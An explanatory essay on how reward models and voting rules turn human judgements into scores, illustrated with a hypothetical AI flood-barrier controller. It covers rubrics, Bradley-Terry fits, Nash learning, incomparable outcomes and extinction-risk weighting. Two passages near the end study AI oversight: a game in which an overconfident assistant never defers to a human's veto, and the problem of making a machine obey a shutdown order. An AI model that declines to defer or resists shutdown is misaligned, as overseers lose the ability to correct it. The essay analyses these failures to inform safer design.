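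For the barriers, the judge model would read the simulated results of plans A and B, along with a principle such as "choose the plan that puts fewer lives at risk". If it gave (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, with the remainder on other words, rescaling the two to sum to 1 would give 0.75 and 0.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two plans' scores would then be ln 3, or about 1.10. Training would move the reward model towards that gap, and the trained model would then give plan A its own score.

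Letting the judge model reason in writing first brought back the problem of unanimity. The judge usually named a winner in its reasoning, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by forcing every probability into the range from 40 to 60 per cent. In Bradley-Terry terms, this limits the difference between two answers' scores to 0.41 in any one comparison, whether it concerns rudeness or a massacre. The researchers chose that limit by hand, and they admit they also selected the principles "in an ad hoc manner".

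Companies now publish much fuller texts, such as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the text to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic wrote the constitution for general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a flood controller might need its own text.

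OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). A judge model that graded flood plans by either text would also need judgement, because neither specifies how much weight to give flooded fields relative to delayed patients.

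### Rubrics with weights

A rubric makes the exchange rates explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a list of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A judge model checked an answer against each criterion, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all of them. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With the same weights, a rubric for the storm might look like this:

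| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in danger of drowning | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Patients can reach the hospital | 0.7 | no | yes |
| The upstream farms stay dry | 0.3 | no | yes |
| The plan avoids flooding people without warning | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Plan B puts people in danger of drowning and makes up the whole loss with the ferry and the farms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. One remedy it considers is to give credit for a group of criteria only if a plan meets all of them.

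Choices in the formula that seem minor also change the incentives. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a standard version that subtracts the weight of a pitfall and raises any negative total to zero. With that formula, a plan that meets none of the positive criteria scores zero whether or not it floods people without warning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that gives credit for each pitfall avoided. A plan that gave a warning but met none of the positive criteria would then earn 0.9/2.9, or 0.31.

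A criterion's actual influence may differ from its assigned weight. Many judge models return a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the average difference in score between answers that meet it and answers that don't. If a judge model's scores differed by 24 points on whether farms were dry but by only 4 on whether anyone was in danger, the farms would count six times as much under equal weights. Rescaling the scores to remove this imbalance can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues tried it on one dataset, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small score difference also magnifies its errors. They got better rankings by limiting how much any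 one criterion could contribute.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the criteria with fixed weights, though the designer gives up control over the weights. On a medical benchmark, policies trained this way showed a relative gain of up to 31 per cent over policies trained on marks given without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than lists written for each question, and machine-written lists did better when the machine was given a reference answer. The city would probably need experts to help write criteria for each kind of storm.

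### Rules with fitted weights

OpenAI has used a method that fits the weights instead of setting them by hand. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. Human raters had sometimes filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions, for example by favouring answers that gave an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. The researchers wrote short propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. The total reward was

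R = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, each φ is mainly one of those probabilities, and each w is a weight.

To find the weights, the researchers wrote rules that sorted answers into ideal, less good and unacceptable, and generated examples of each. For every pair, the fitting procedure minimised

max( 0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better) ),

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by 1. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss gives no reason to widen a gap beyond that point, so unanimous rankings cause no runaway scores. But the margin of 1 is another number that the designers chose, and it is the same for every pair.

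Suppose an ordinary reward model gives plan A a score of 1.0. A grader then estimates a 0.95 probability that water enters an occupied home and a 0.8 probability that everyone has time to leave. If the fitted weights for these propositions are −2 and 1.5, the total is 1.0 − 1.9 + 1.2 = 0.3. The engineers don't choose the weights, but they do write the propositions and decide which kinds of plan are unacceptable. If they put plans that kill one person and plans that kill a thousand in the same unacceptable category, there would be no basis for scoring them differently when fitting the weights.

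Mu and colleagues needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. The resulting chatbot scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. The chatbot trained on human ratings never gave an unsafe answer in that test but refused about 15 per cent of harmless requests. The method also depended on a capable grader. The largest model judged the propositions correctly 93.6 per cent of the time, and the smallest only 43.8 per cent.

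A reward model can also learn from both choices between answers and separate attribute scores, though designers still have to name the attributes. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that learning the two from a shared internal representation improved both, and that a model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion.

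### Fuzzy logic

In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The degree is not a probability. "The water in the cellar is deep" may be true to degree 0.75 even if everyone knows the water's depth to the centimetre.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) apply this to a care robot that should refuse to open the curtains while a patient is undressed, unless the patient is highly distressed. The robot uses the patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Curves drawn in advance convert each reading into degrees of membership in categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". Rules assign a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 to each of the 81 combinations of categories. A rule's strength is the lowest degree of membership among its conditions, and the final score is the average of the rules' distress levels, weighted by strength.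 In the paper's example, the score is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. The paper does not test whether the curves or the threshold match real patients' distress.

The same procedure could score plan A. Suppose that, on the engineers' curves, 40 centimetres of water is "deep" to degree 0.75 and "shallow" to degree 0.25, and two hours' warning is "short" to degree 0.4 and "long" to degree 0.6.

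| Water | Warning | Strength of rule | Harm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Short | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Deep | Long | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Shallow | Short | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shallow | Long | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is 0.795/1.5, or 0.53, and its negative could serve as the reward. Residents could inspect every step and object to any number in it, which is hard to do with a neural network. But the designers would have specified all the categories, curves, rules and harm levels by hand.

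Graded membership suits harm that comes in degrees, but it helps less with fuzziness in the strict sense. Giving the permanent removal of the eastern district's residents a membership of 0.5 in "protection" would only make a decision look like a measurement. The score also cannot exceed 0.8, because it is an average of the harm levels. Deep water with little warning would therefore score the same in one street as across the whole city, unless somebody added a rule for the number of people affected.

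## Combining judges who disagree

The river city's reward model gives each flood plan one score, however many people judged it. If the judges want different things, that score doesn't represent any particular judge. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes it as the score of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's answers. Whether this user sides with the majority depends on how the engineers fit the score, and the answer is known exactly for the Bradley-Terry model.

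### The voting rule inside the fit

Suppose 100 judges compare three plans. As before, plan A closes the main barrier, and plan B leaves it open and gives two hours' warning. Plan C is now a near copy of B that sends the warning ten minutes later. Fifty-one judges rank the plans A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, by 51 to 49. A plan's *Borda score*, named after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda, is the chance that a random judge prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. By that measure B is well ahead:

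| Plan | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices, with A set to zero. B again ranks first, but the scores imply that 67 per cent of judges prefer B to A, when only 49 per cent do.

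Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the two rankings always agree if judges compare every pair equally often, comparisons are unlimited and the model is free to give each option any score. The proof is short. Write s(d) for the chance of winning that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a score gap of d. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss, which requires that for every plan x

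sum over rivals y of s(r_x − r_y) = sum over rivals y of P(x over y).

In other words, each plan's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Adding half a win to both sides, for the plan's comparison with itself, turns the left side into f(r_x), where f(t) is the sum of s(t − r_y) over all the plans. The function f is the same for every plan and rises with t. A plan with more actual wins therefore has a higher score, and ranking plans by wins is the same as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

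Real reward models compute scores from descriptions of the options, so they can't assign each option an arbitrary score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda's rule at least respects unanimity, so a plan that everyone prefers to another also ranks above it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison. For example, if most of the data concern the ferry, the weights that best predict those choices may reverse the ranking of a rarer pair on which all the judges agree.

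### The case for compromise

Borda's rule is defensible here, because every judge ranks B first or second, while 49 of them rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, which is sensible for a city whose residents have to go on living together. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the fit generally ranks options by their average value if judges' values differ from that average only by random amounts that follow the same pattern for every option.

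Critics object that the rule favours bland options over ones that some people have strong reasons to want. It can also overrule a majority, as it does here. But B's lead in this example has little to do with compromise. B is ahead only because the list includes plan C, a slightly worse version of B for it to beat. If the engineers delete C, the Borda scores become 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, and A wins, although no judge has changed their mind about either plan.

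In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) produced the same reversal in a small language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population in which three people in five ranked blue, red, green and the other two ranked red, green, blue. The model trained on the fitted reward nearly always named red as its favourite colour. When the researchers took green off the list, it named blue.

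### Near copies

Near copies are hard to avoid when a machine generates the options. A flood simulator might produce forty variants of one gate setting and two of another. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of judge that differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art.

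To fix this, they weight each option by how much of the space of possible options lies closer to it than to any other, so that a cluster of near copies shares roughly the weight of a single option. With these weights, the scores in the Paris test hardly changed. They also prove that adding a close enough copy can change the weighted scores only slightly. The method still requires someone to define "close", and they don't claim to know how common the problem is in real data.

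The proof also assumes that people choose almost at random between near copies, and plan C breaks that assumption because every judge prefers the earlier warning. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still leads A by 0.62 to 0.505, counting a plan's comparison with itself as half a win. Weighting therefore helps less with small differences that everyone notices than with meaningless variation.

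Judges could exploit the same weakness. If A's 51 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda scores would be 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove it. The main example is random dictatorship, which draws one judge at random and follows that person's ranking. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but the city would choose A or B with nearly equal probability.

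### Preferences that go in a circle

Now suppose C is a quite different plan, and three equal groups of judges rank the plans from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

Every plan has a Borda score of 0.5, so the fitted scores are all equal. They predict an even split on every pair, but each pair actually splits two to one. Equal scores also don't favor any plan during training, so tiny errors in the fit determine what the policy does. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their model on a cycle of this kind, it named green every time, although the population's preferences did not favor green overall.

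It is unclear how often real judges form cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of judges grows, but this can't hold in every setting. With three options and judges who rank them at random, the chance levels off at about 9 per cent. Adding options creates more opportunities for a cycle, while shared priorities, such as a common fear of drowning, make one less likely.

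### Reducing the answers to majority votes

Many teams take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda's rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. In the first example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins whether or not C is on the list.

The drawback is that a 51–49 split now counts as much as a unanimous choice, so the reward model never learns that 49 judges ranked A last. Cycles still produce ties, since each plan in the loop beats one rival. Near copies can still matter. For example, adding a slightly worse copy of C to the loop would give B and C a second win each, but not A.

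*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats the choice of loss function as a choice of voting rule and designs losses that imitate several rules, including Copeland's. The paper cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that no rule for combining rankings can have every desirable property. Its Copeland-style loss gives up one such property, that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

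### Optimising the comparisons directly

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a single score. Their preference model reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. The policy then trains to do as well as possible against its most successful rival:

π* = the policy π with the highest value of [ the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π over π′) ].

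The solution to this game between two policies is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. In practice, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the version it started from, so many past versions don't have to be stored.

If one option beats every other by majority, the solution always chooses it. In the 51–49 city, it chooses plan A whether or not C is an option. In the three-way cycle, it chooses each plan a third of the time, because each plan loses two to one to another. Voting theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second copy of their model this way. It named each colour about a third of the time in the cycle and kept choosing blue in the earlier test.

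Small changes in the population also affect the lottery less. Suppose the three groups in the cycle have 34, 33 and 33 members. Plan A's Borda score rises to 0.505, slightly ahead of the others, so a policy that maximises the fitted score will always choose A. The lottery chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 34, 32 and 34 per cent.

Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by how well they serve people on average. They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by a number β, so a larger β means more decisive choices. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average the method achieves. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, and Nash learning reaches that limit. The standard method's distortion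 is at least about β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially if training must also keep the policy close to its starting point. At β = 5, the limit is about 2.5, so even Nash learning might deliver only two fifths of the best achievable average.

There is less direct evidence from real language tasks. In a summarisation test, a large language model preferred summaries from the best Nash-trained policy to those from a conventionally trained policy about 60 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues say the comparison wasn't fair, because the two policies learned from different kinds of model.

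The method has some drawbacks for a flood controller. Varying a chatbot's answers is harmless, but a lottery over flood plans would let chance decide which district floods. Some residents might consider that fair, though it would be hard to prepare for. Without a score for each outcome, engineers also couldn't directly check how the system rates a particular storm. The method also still lets a bare majority get its way every time.

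### Modelling the range of judges

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores but give each option a range of them, to represent the different values that different judges would assign. They call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

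where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training adjusts both μ and σ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. More data need not shrink σ, because it measures disagreement and not a shortage of evidence.

A cautious designer can then reward the low end of the range, such as the first percentile. Suppose one plan has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first plan has the higher mean, but its first percentile is about −5, compared with −0.2 for the second, so the second plan gets the higher reward.

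The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the model wasn't told which. This conflict showed up in the spread of values. The answers themselves explained 53 per cent of the variation in value, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when the model trained on only one kind of rating. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. Scoring by the first percentile reduced this to 13.4 per cent in a version that used a fixed set of possible values, and to 20.3 per cent in one that used bell curves. Accuracy in predicting which answer people found more helpful fell by about two percentage points.

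A low percentile penalises disagreement of any kind, even when most people find a plan acceptable and a few love it. The formula also draws the two values independently, as though a different judge had valued each plan, so it can show that a plan is contested but not who would be worse off under it.

### A minority that would bear the harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms the students who needed to know about the grants.

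The flood barriers could produce a worse case. Suppose a gate setting keeps a road open, which is worth 1 point to each of 90 judges, but floods the homes of the other 10, who lose 50 points each. The average effect is a loss of 4.1 points per judge. Yet 90 per cent of judges choose the setting, so the reward model learns a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in its favour. The gap would be the same if the other 10 only mildly disliked the setting. Using majority labels or Nash learning would also lead to this setting.

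Asking people how much they would pay is one way to recover the missing strengths of preference, and asking each judge more questions is another. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split into two passionate halves, because both divide evenly. Under some assumptions about how people's values are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of judge. Intuitively, people who don't care will often give inconsistent answers, while people with strong views rarely will. The method requires the city to record which answers came from the same person.

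Engineers can also fit a separate reward model to each district and train the policy to raise the lowest score, an approach called MaxMin. It protects the eastern district only if somebody has identified that district as a group. The separate scores also have no common zero or unit, so the designers have to decide what makes one district worse off than another. A small group with extreme demands could control the barriers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts MaxMin among the methods that make the voting rule more explicit, but cautions that parts of this research are not yet settled practice. No voting rule can give weight to residents who were never asked, and the survey also points out that pooled answers from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't amount to society's preferences.

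The remaining option is to give people rights that a vote can't override, such as a final say over whether their own home may be flooded. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to this idea. If a rule has to accept any set of preferences and follow every unanimous choice, it can guarantee such a right to at most one person. Giving this right to everyone in a district therefore means dropping one of those conditions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that people with conflicting values should negotiate the standards an AI system must meet, instead of having the system maximise their combined preferences. The districts might agree, for example, that no plan may flood an occupied home without two hours' warning, and then use the learned score to choose among the plans that comply.

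## Comparing outcomes that do not fit on one scale

A single score can fail even without disagreement between people. Suppose the river city left everything to one thoughtful judge who had all the facts and as much time as she liked. There would still be pairs of outcomes she could not rank. Under plan D, the river destroys the old town, where the city began but nobody lives now. Plan E saves the old town by permanently moving 300 people out of the eastern district. Nobody is hurt under either plan. The judge doesn't think either plan is better than the other.

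Plans D and E are not equally good, as we can show with what Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls the small-improvement test. Plan D+ is the same as D, except that firefighters also rescue the town archive. D+ is clearly better than D, so if D and E were equal, D+ would also be better than E. But the judge is as torn between D+ and E as she was between D and E. D and E are therefore *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. (Many philosophers say "incommensurable".) Wang's example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student would still have been torn if the army had offered him a slightly more useful posting.

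A ranking is *complete* if, for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is *partial* if it leaves some pairs unranked. Both kinds must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Numerical scores always produce a complete ranking, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no reward can describe this judge correctly. If D and E get the same score, any credit for the archive ranks D+ above E, and giving D+ that score too would mean giving the archive no credit.

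Some philosophers hold that one of the plans is better but the judge can't tell which. Wang describes this as a minority view and rejects it without argument. If this view is right, a single correct score exists, but the judge's answers would not reveal it.

### What a forced choice records

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what happens when a judge has to pick one of two incomparable options. They assume that the judge cares about two values and, when forced to choose, adds them up with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. The chance that she picks x over y is then approximately

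Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where d₁ and d₂ are x's leads on the two values (negative if y is ahead), t is the average weight on the first value, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, as before.

Suppose plan D leads by 4 points on keeping people in their homes, and plan E leads by 4 points on heritage. If the judge's weight on homes averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge picks D 69 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would score D about 0.8 higher, the same gap it would give if D were slightly better and the judge sometimes made mistakes. A policy that maximised the score would then choose D every time. Multiplying both leads by 100 leaves the figure at 69 per cent, so the gap in scores can be small even when the conflict between homes and heritage is very large.

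Benavoli and colleagues also analyze a simple game in which an assistant can carry out its own plan, do nothing, or defer to a human who may veto the plan. If the assistant holds a single best guess about what the human wants, and her answers look error-prone, deferring is never its best move, because it expects her veto to be a mistake more often than a correction. Forcing a perfectly consistent person to choose between incomparable options makes her answers look error-prone. The result depends on the assistant having no uncertainty about its guess, but an ordinary reward model meets this condition because it outputs one number and no measure of uncertainty.

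They propose letting judges keep both options and fitting several scores instead of one. In a small artificial example, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover the ranking of the options on each of two hidden scales. Wang doubts that this would work with the public, because raters would have to distinguish being unable to compare two options from knowing too little about them or being indifferent between them. That takes careful conceptual work, and a few trained experts would not represent everyone else.

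The city could avoid the vocabulary by running the small-improvement test itself, asking a judge to compare D with E and later D+ with E. The test can mislead when the judge notices only large differences. Suppose she notices no difference smaller than 1 point, and D, E and D+ are worth 0, 0.8 and 1.1 on a single scale. She prefers D+ to D but can't separate E from either. Improving D by more than 2 points would always make her prefer it to E. If she still can't choose after a much bigger improvement, poor discrimination doesn't explain her hesitation.

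### Rankings of whole populations

Incomparability can also come from principles that seem hard to deny. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and a system that protected humanity could hardly avoid such comparisons. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies the results of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to AI. The simplest of them uses four conditions:

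- **Quality.** Some population of equally and extremely well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** If a well-off group shares the world with enough badly-off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a level slightly above that of the badly-off.
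- **Egalitarian dominance.** Of two populations of the same size, one with complete equality is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

To use invented numbers, suppose the first condition describes a population of a million people with a welfare of 100 each. Raising their welfare to 101 and adding a vast number of people with a welfare of 1 produces a population that is at least as good, by dominance addition. If the added group is large enough, a population of the same size in which everyone has a welfare of 2 is at least as good as that one, by inequality aversion. Raising everyone to 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance, so the final population is better than the original million. But lives with a welfare of 3 are still barely worth living, so the quality condition implies that the original million are at least as good as the final population. These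 conclusions contradict each other, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

Learning the ranking from people does not avoid this problem. As Eckersley points out, a network that gives each outcome one number produces a complete ranking, so it must break at least one condition, and the judges' own answers to a series of such comparisons would conflict. Their answers would form a loop like the voting cycles in the previous section, except that this loop can occur in a single person's convictions. Fixing an exchange rate between, say, total and average welfare does not help either, because a rate that seemed sensible for today's population could make the total far outweigh the average if the population grew greatly.

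Another response is to give up one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which condition to give up.

The proposal is to give the system a partial ranking instead, which leaves some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons around the loop must be undecided. If only the last one were left undecided, the system would accept the three steps from the original million to the final population, and by transitivity it would have to rank the final population higher.

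Eckersley also considers a system that gives each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n conditions in a loop, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/n. With four conditions, at least one must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken.

### What to do when no option ranks highest

When a system has only a partial ranking, sometimes no available option is at least as good as all the others. Eckersley writes that the system could then do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look harder for a better one, or carry out research that might show which option is better. None of these is ideal. If the system asks the river city's council, for example, the council may not be able to meet before the river peaks.

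If the controller treats incomparable plans as interchangeable, it can end up with a worse plan than it started with. It might switch from D+ to E, since E is no worse, and later from E to D for the same reason, even though D is worse than D+. It can avoid this by remembering the plans it has given up and never switching to one that is worse than any of them.

When there is time, the best option is to look harder. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model an agent that faces two acts, each better on one of two values. The agent examines one act more closely by splitting it into more specific versions. If one version turns out to be at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on one, the agent can choose it without deciding how much either value is worth. For example, "close the main barrier" could mean closing it now or after the evening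 ferry, and closing it later might both keep the centre dry and get the patients to hospital. London and Mohseni prove that the chance of finding such a version is above zero unless the agent's beliefs already exclude it. This guarantee is weak, and some dilemmas will remain however long the agent searches.

### Extinction against smaller harms

Many people feel that human extinction does not belong on the same scale as flooded cellars. One way to respect this is to give extinction *absolute priority*, so that the system compares options by their extinction risk first and by other harms only if those risks are equal. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Each option's score is then a list of numbers, which decision theorists call a lexicographic utility.

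Benavoli and colleagues reach the same structure from a different problem, which is how to make a machine shut down when told to, whatever else it is doing. They first try a bonus for obeying. The bonus has to exceed anything the machine could gain by disobeying, but those gains add up over its tasks, so any finite bonus is too small if there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so an obedient machine would get the same utility from good work as from bad. A lexicographic utility solves both problems. It gives up the Archimedean property, that enough copies of a small amount will exceed a large one.

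If preventing extinction had absolute priority, other harms would almost never count, because two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk of extinction. The controller would flood an occupied district to lower that risk by one part in a trillion trillion. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that a strict rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive, because any drive could kill someone. They recommend absolute priority mainly for the shutdown instruction, which is clear and has consequences engineers can prepare for. Ignoring very small risks doesn't solve the problem, because a million actions that each add slightly less than one in a billion would together add almost one in a thousand.

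The second possibility is to give extinction a finite weight. If extinction counts as eight billion deaths, a one-in-a-billion risk of it counts as eight expected deaths, and the system should accept that risk to save nine people. A million such decisions would save nine million people and create a chance of about one in a thousand that everybody dies. If a flooded cellar counts as a hundred-thousandth of a death, the system should also accept the one-in-a-billion risk to keep slightly more than 800,000 cellars dry. Including people not yet born would make the weight on extinction far larger, but how much larger depends on unresolved questions in population ethics.

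A third possibility is to put a ceiling on what all smaller harms together can count for, which makes this a *bounded utility*. Suppose that d deaths short of extinction cost d/(d + 1,000,000) points, which never quite reaches 1, and that extinction costs 8,000 points. For small numbers of deaths this closely matches the finite weight, but for large numbers the two differ greatly:

| Method | Largest extinction risk accepted to save 8 people | To save 80 million people |
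|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | none | none |
| Finite weight | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 |
| Bounded utility | 1 in a billion | 1 in 8,100 |

On this scale, no smaller harm could justify an extinction risk above 1 in 8,000. But additional victims of a great disaster hardly count. The first million deaths count for 0.5 points, while the eleventh million count for less than 0.008. A policy using this scale would accept an even chance of a billion deaths (0.5 points) to avoid ten million certain ones (0.91 points), so the formula builds in the scope insensitivity seen in the bird survey. The designers must also decide whether the count of deaths restarts with every decision. If it does, a long series of small risks can still add up to a large one. If it doesn't, people count for less because others died earlier.

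Ordinary comparisons can't show which of these methods a judge would endorse, because all three rank an extinction as worse than any number of flooded cellars the world could contain. To tell the methods apart, the city would have to ask about tiny risks, which nobody can judge from experience. In practice, a reward model that outputs one finite number already rules out absolute priority over an unlimited series of smaller harms, and the shape of its scoring function determines which of the remaining methods it follows.

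### Ranking fuzzy numbers

Designers who don't want to reduce a harm to a single number can describe it with a range. The care robot's fuzzy rules produced one score, but fuzzy logic also has *fuzzy numbers*, which express amounts such as "about 10". Three values define a triangular fuzzy number. If harm X is (0, 10, 30), the value 10 fits it completely, and the degree of fit falls steadily to zero at 0 and at 30. Harm Y, at (8, 12, 14), peaks at a slightly higher value but has a much narrower range.

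To choose the smaller harm, a system needs some way to rank X and Y. It could compare the peaks, which makes X the smaller harm. It could also compare centroids, the points at which the triangles would balance. *OWA aggregation of multi-criteria with mixed uncertain fuzzy satisfactions* (2019) gives the general formula, which divides the integral of x·f(x) by the integral of f(x), where f(x) is the degree of fit. For a triangle, this is just the average of the three corners, and it makes Y the smaller harm. Other methods emphasise one end of the range:

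| Method | Harm X | Harm Y | Smaller harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 10 | 12 | X |
| Centroid | 13.3 | 11.3 | Y |
| Lower corner plus peak (optimistic) | 10 | 20 | X |
| Peak plus upper corner (pessimistic) | 40 | 26 | Y |

Ranking methods can meet the same reasonable requirements and still disagree. *Regular Orders for Triangular Fuzzy Numbers and the Weak Law of Trichotomy* (Dos Santos Filho, 2025) requires that adding the same amount to both sides, or multiplying both by the same positive number, should not reverse a ranking, and that a fuzzy number whose three corners are all at least as high as another's should never rank below it. Ranking by peak and ranking by centroid, each with suitable rules for breaking ties, meet these requirements, as do the optimistic and pessimistic methods. The peak and centroid rankings also pass a further test concerning positive and negative numbers,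 but they rank X and Y in opposite orders.

The requirement about corners defines a partial ranking called the Klir-Yuan order. *Admissible orders on fuzzy numbers* (2020) points out that this order agrees with the usual order on ordinary numbers but leaves some pairs of fuzzy numbers unranked. It doesn't rank X and Y, for example, because X's first and second corners are lower than Y's but its third is higher. Every method in the table agrees with the Klir-Yuan order on the pairs that order ranks, so the methods can contradict one another only on pairs it leaves unranked.

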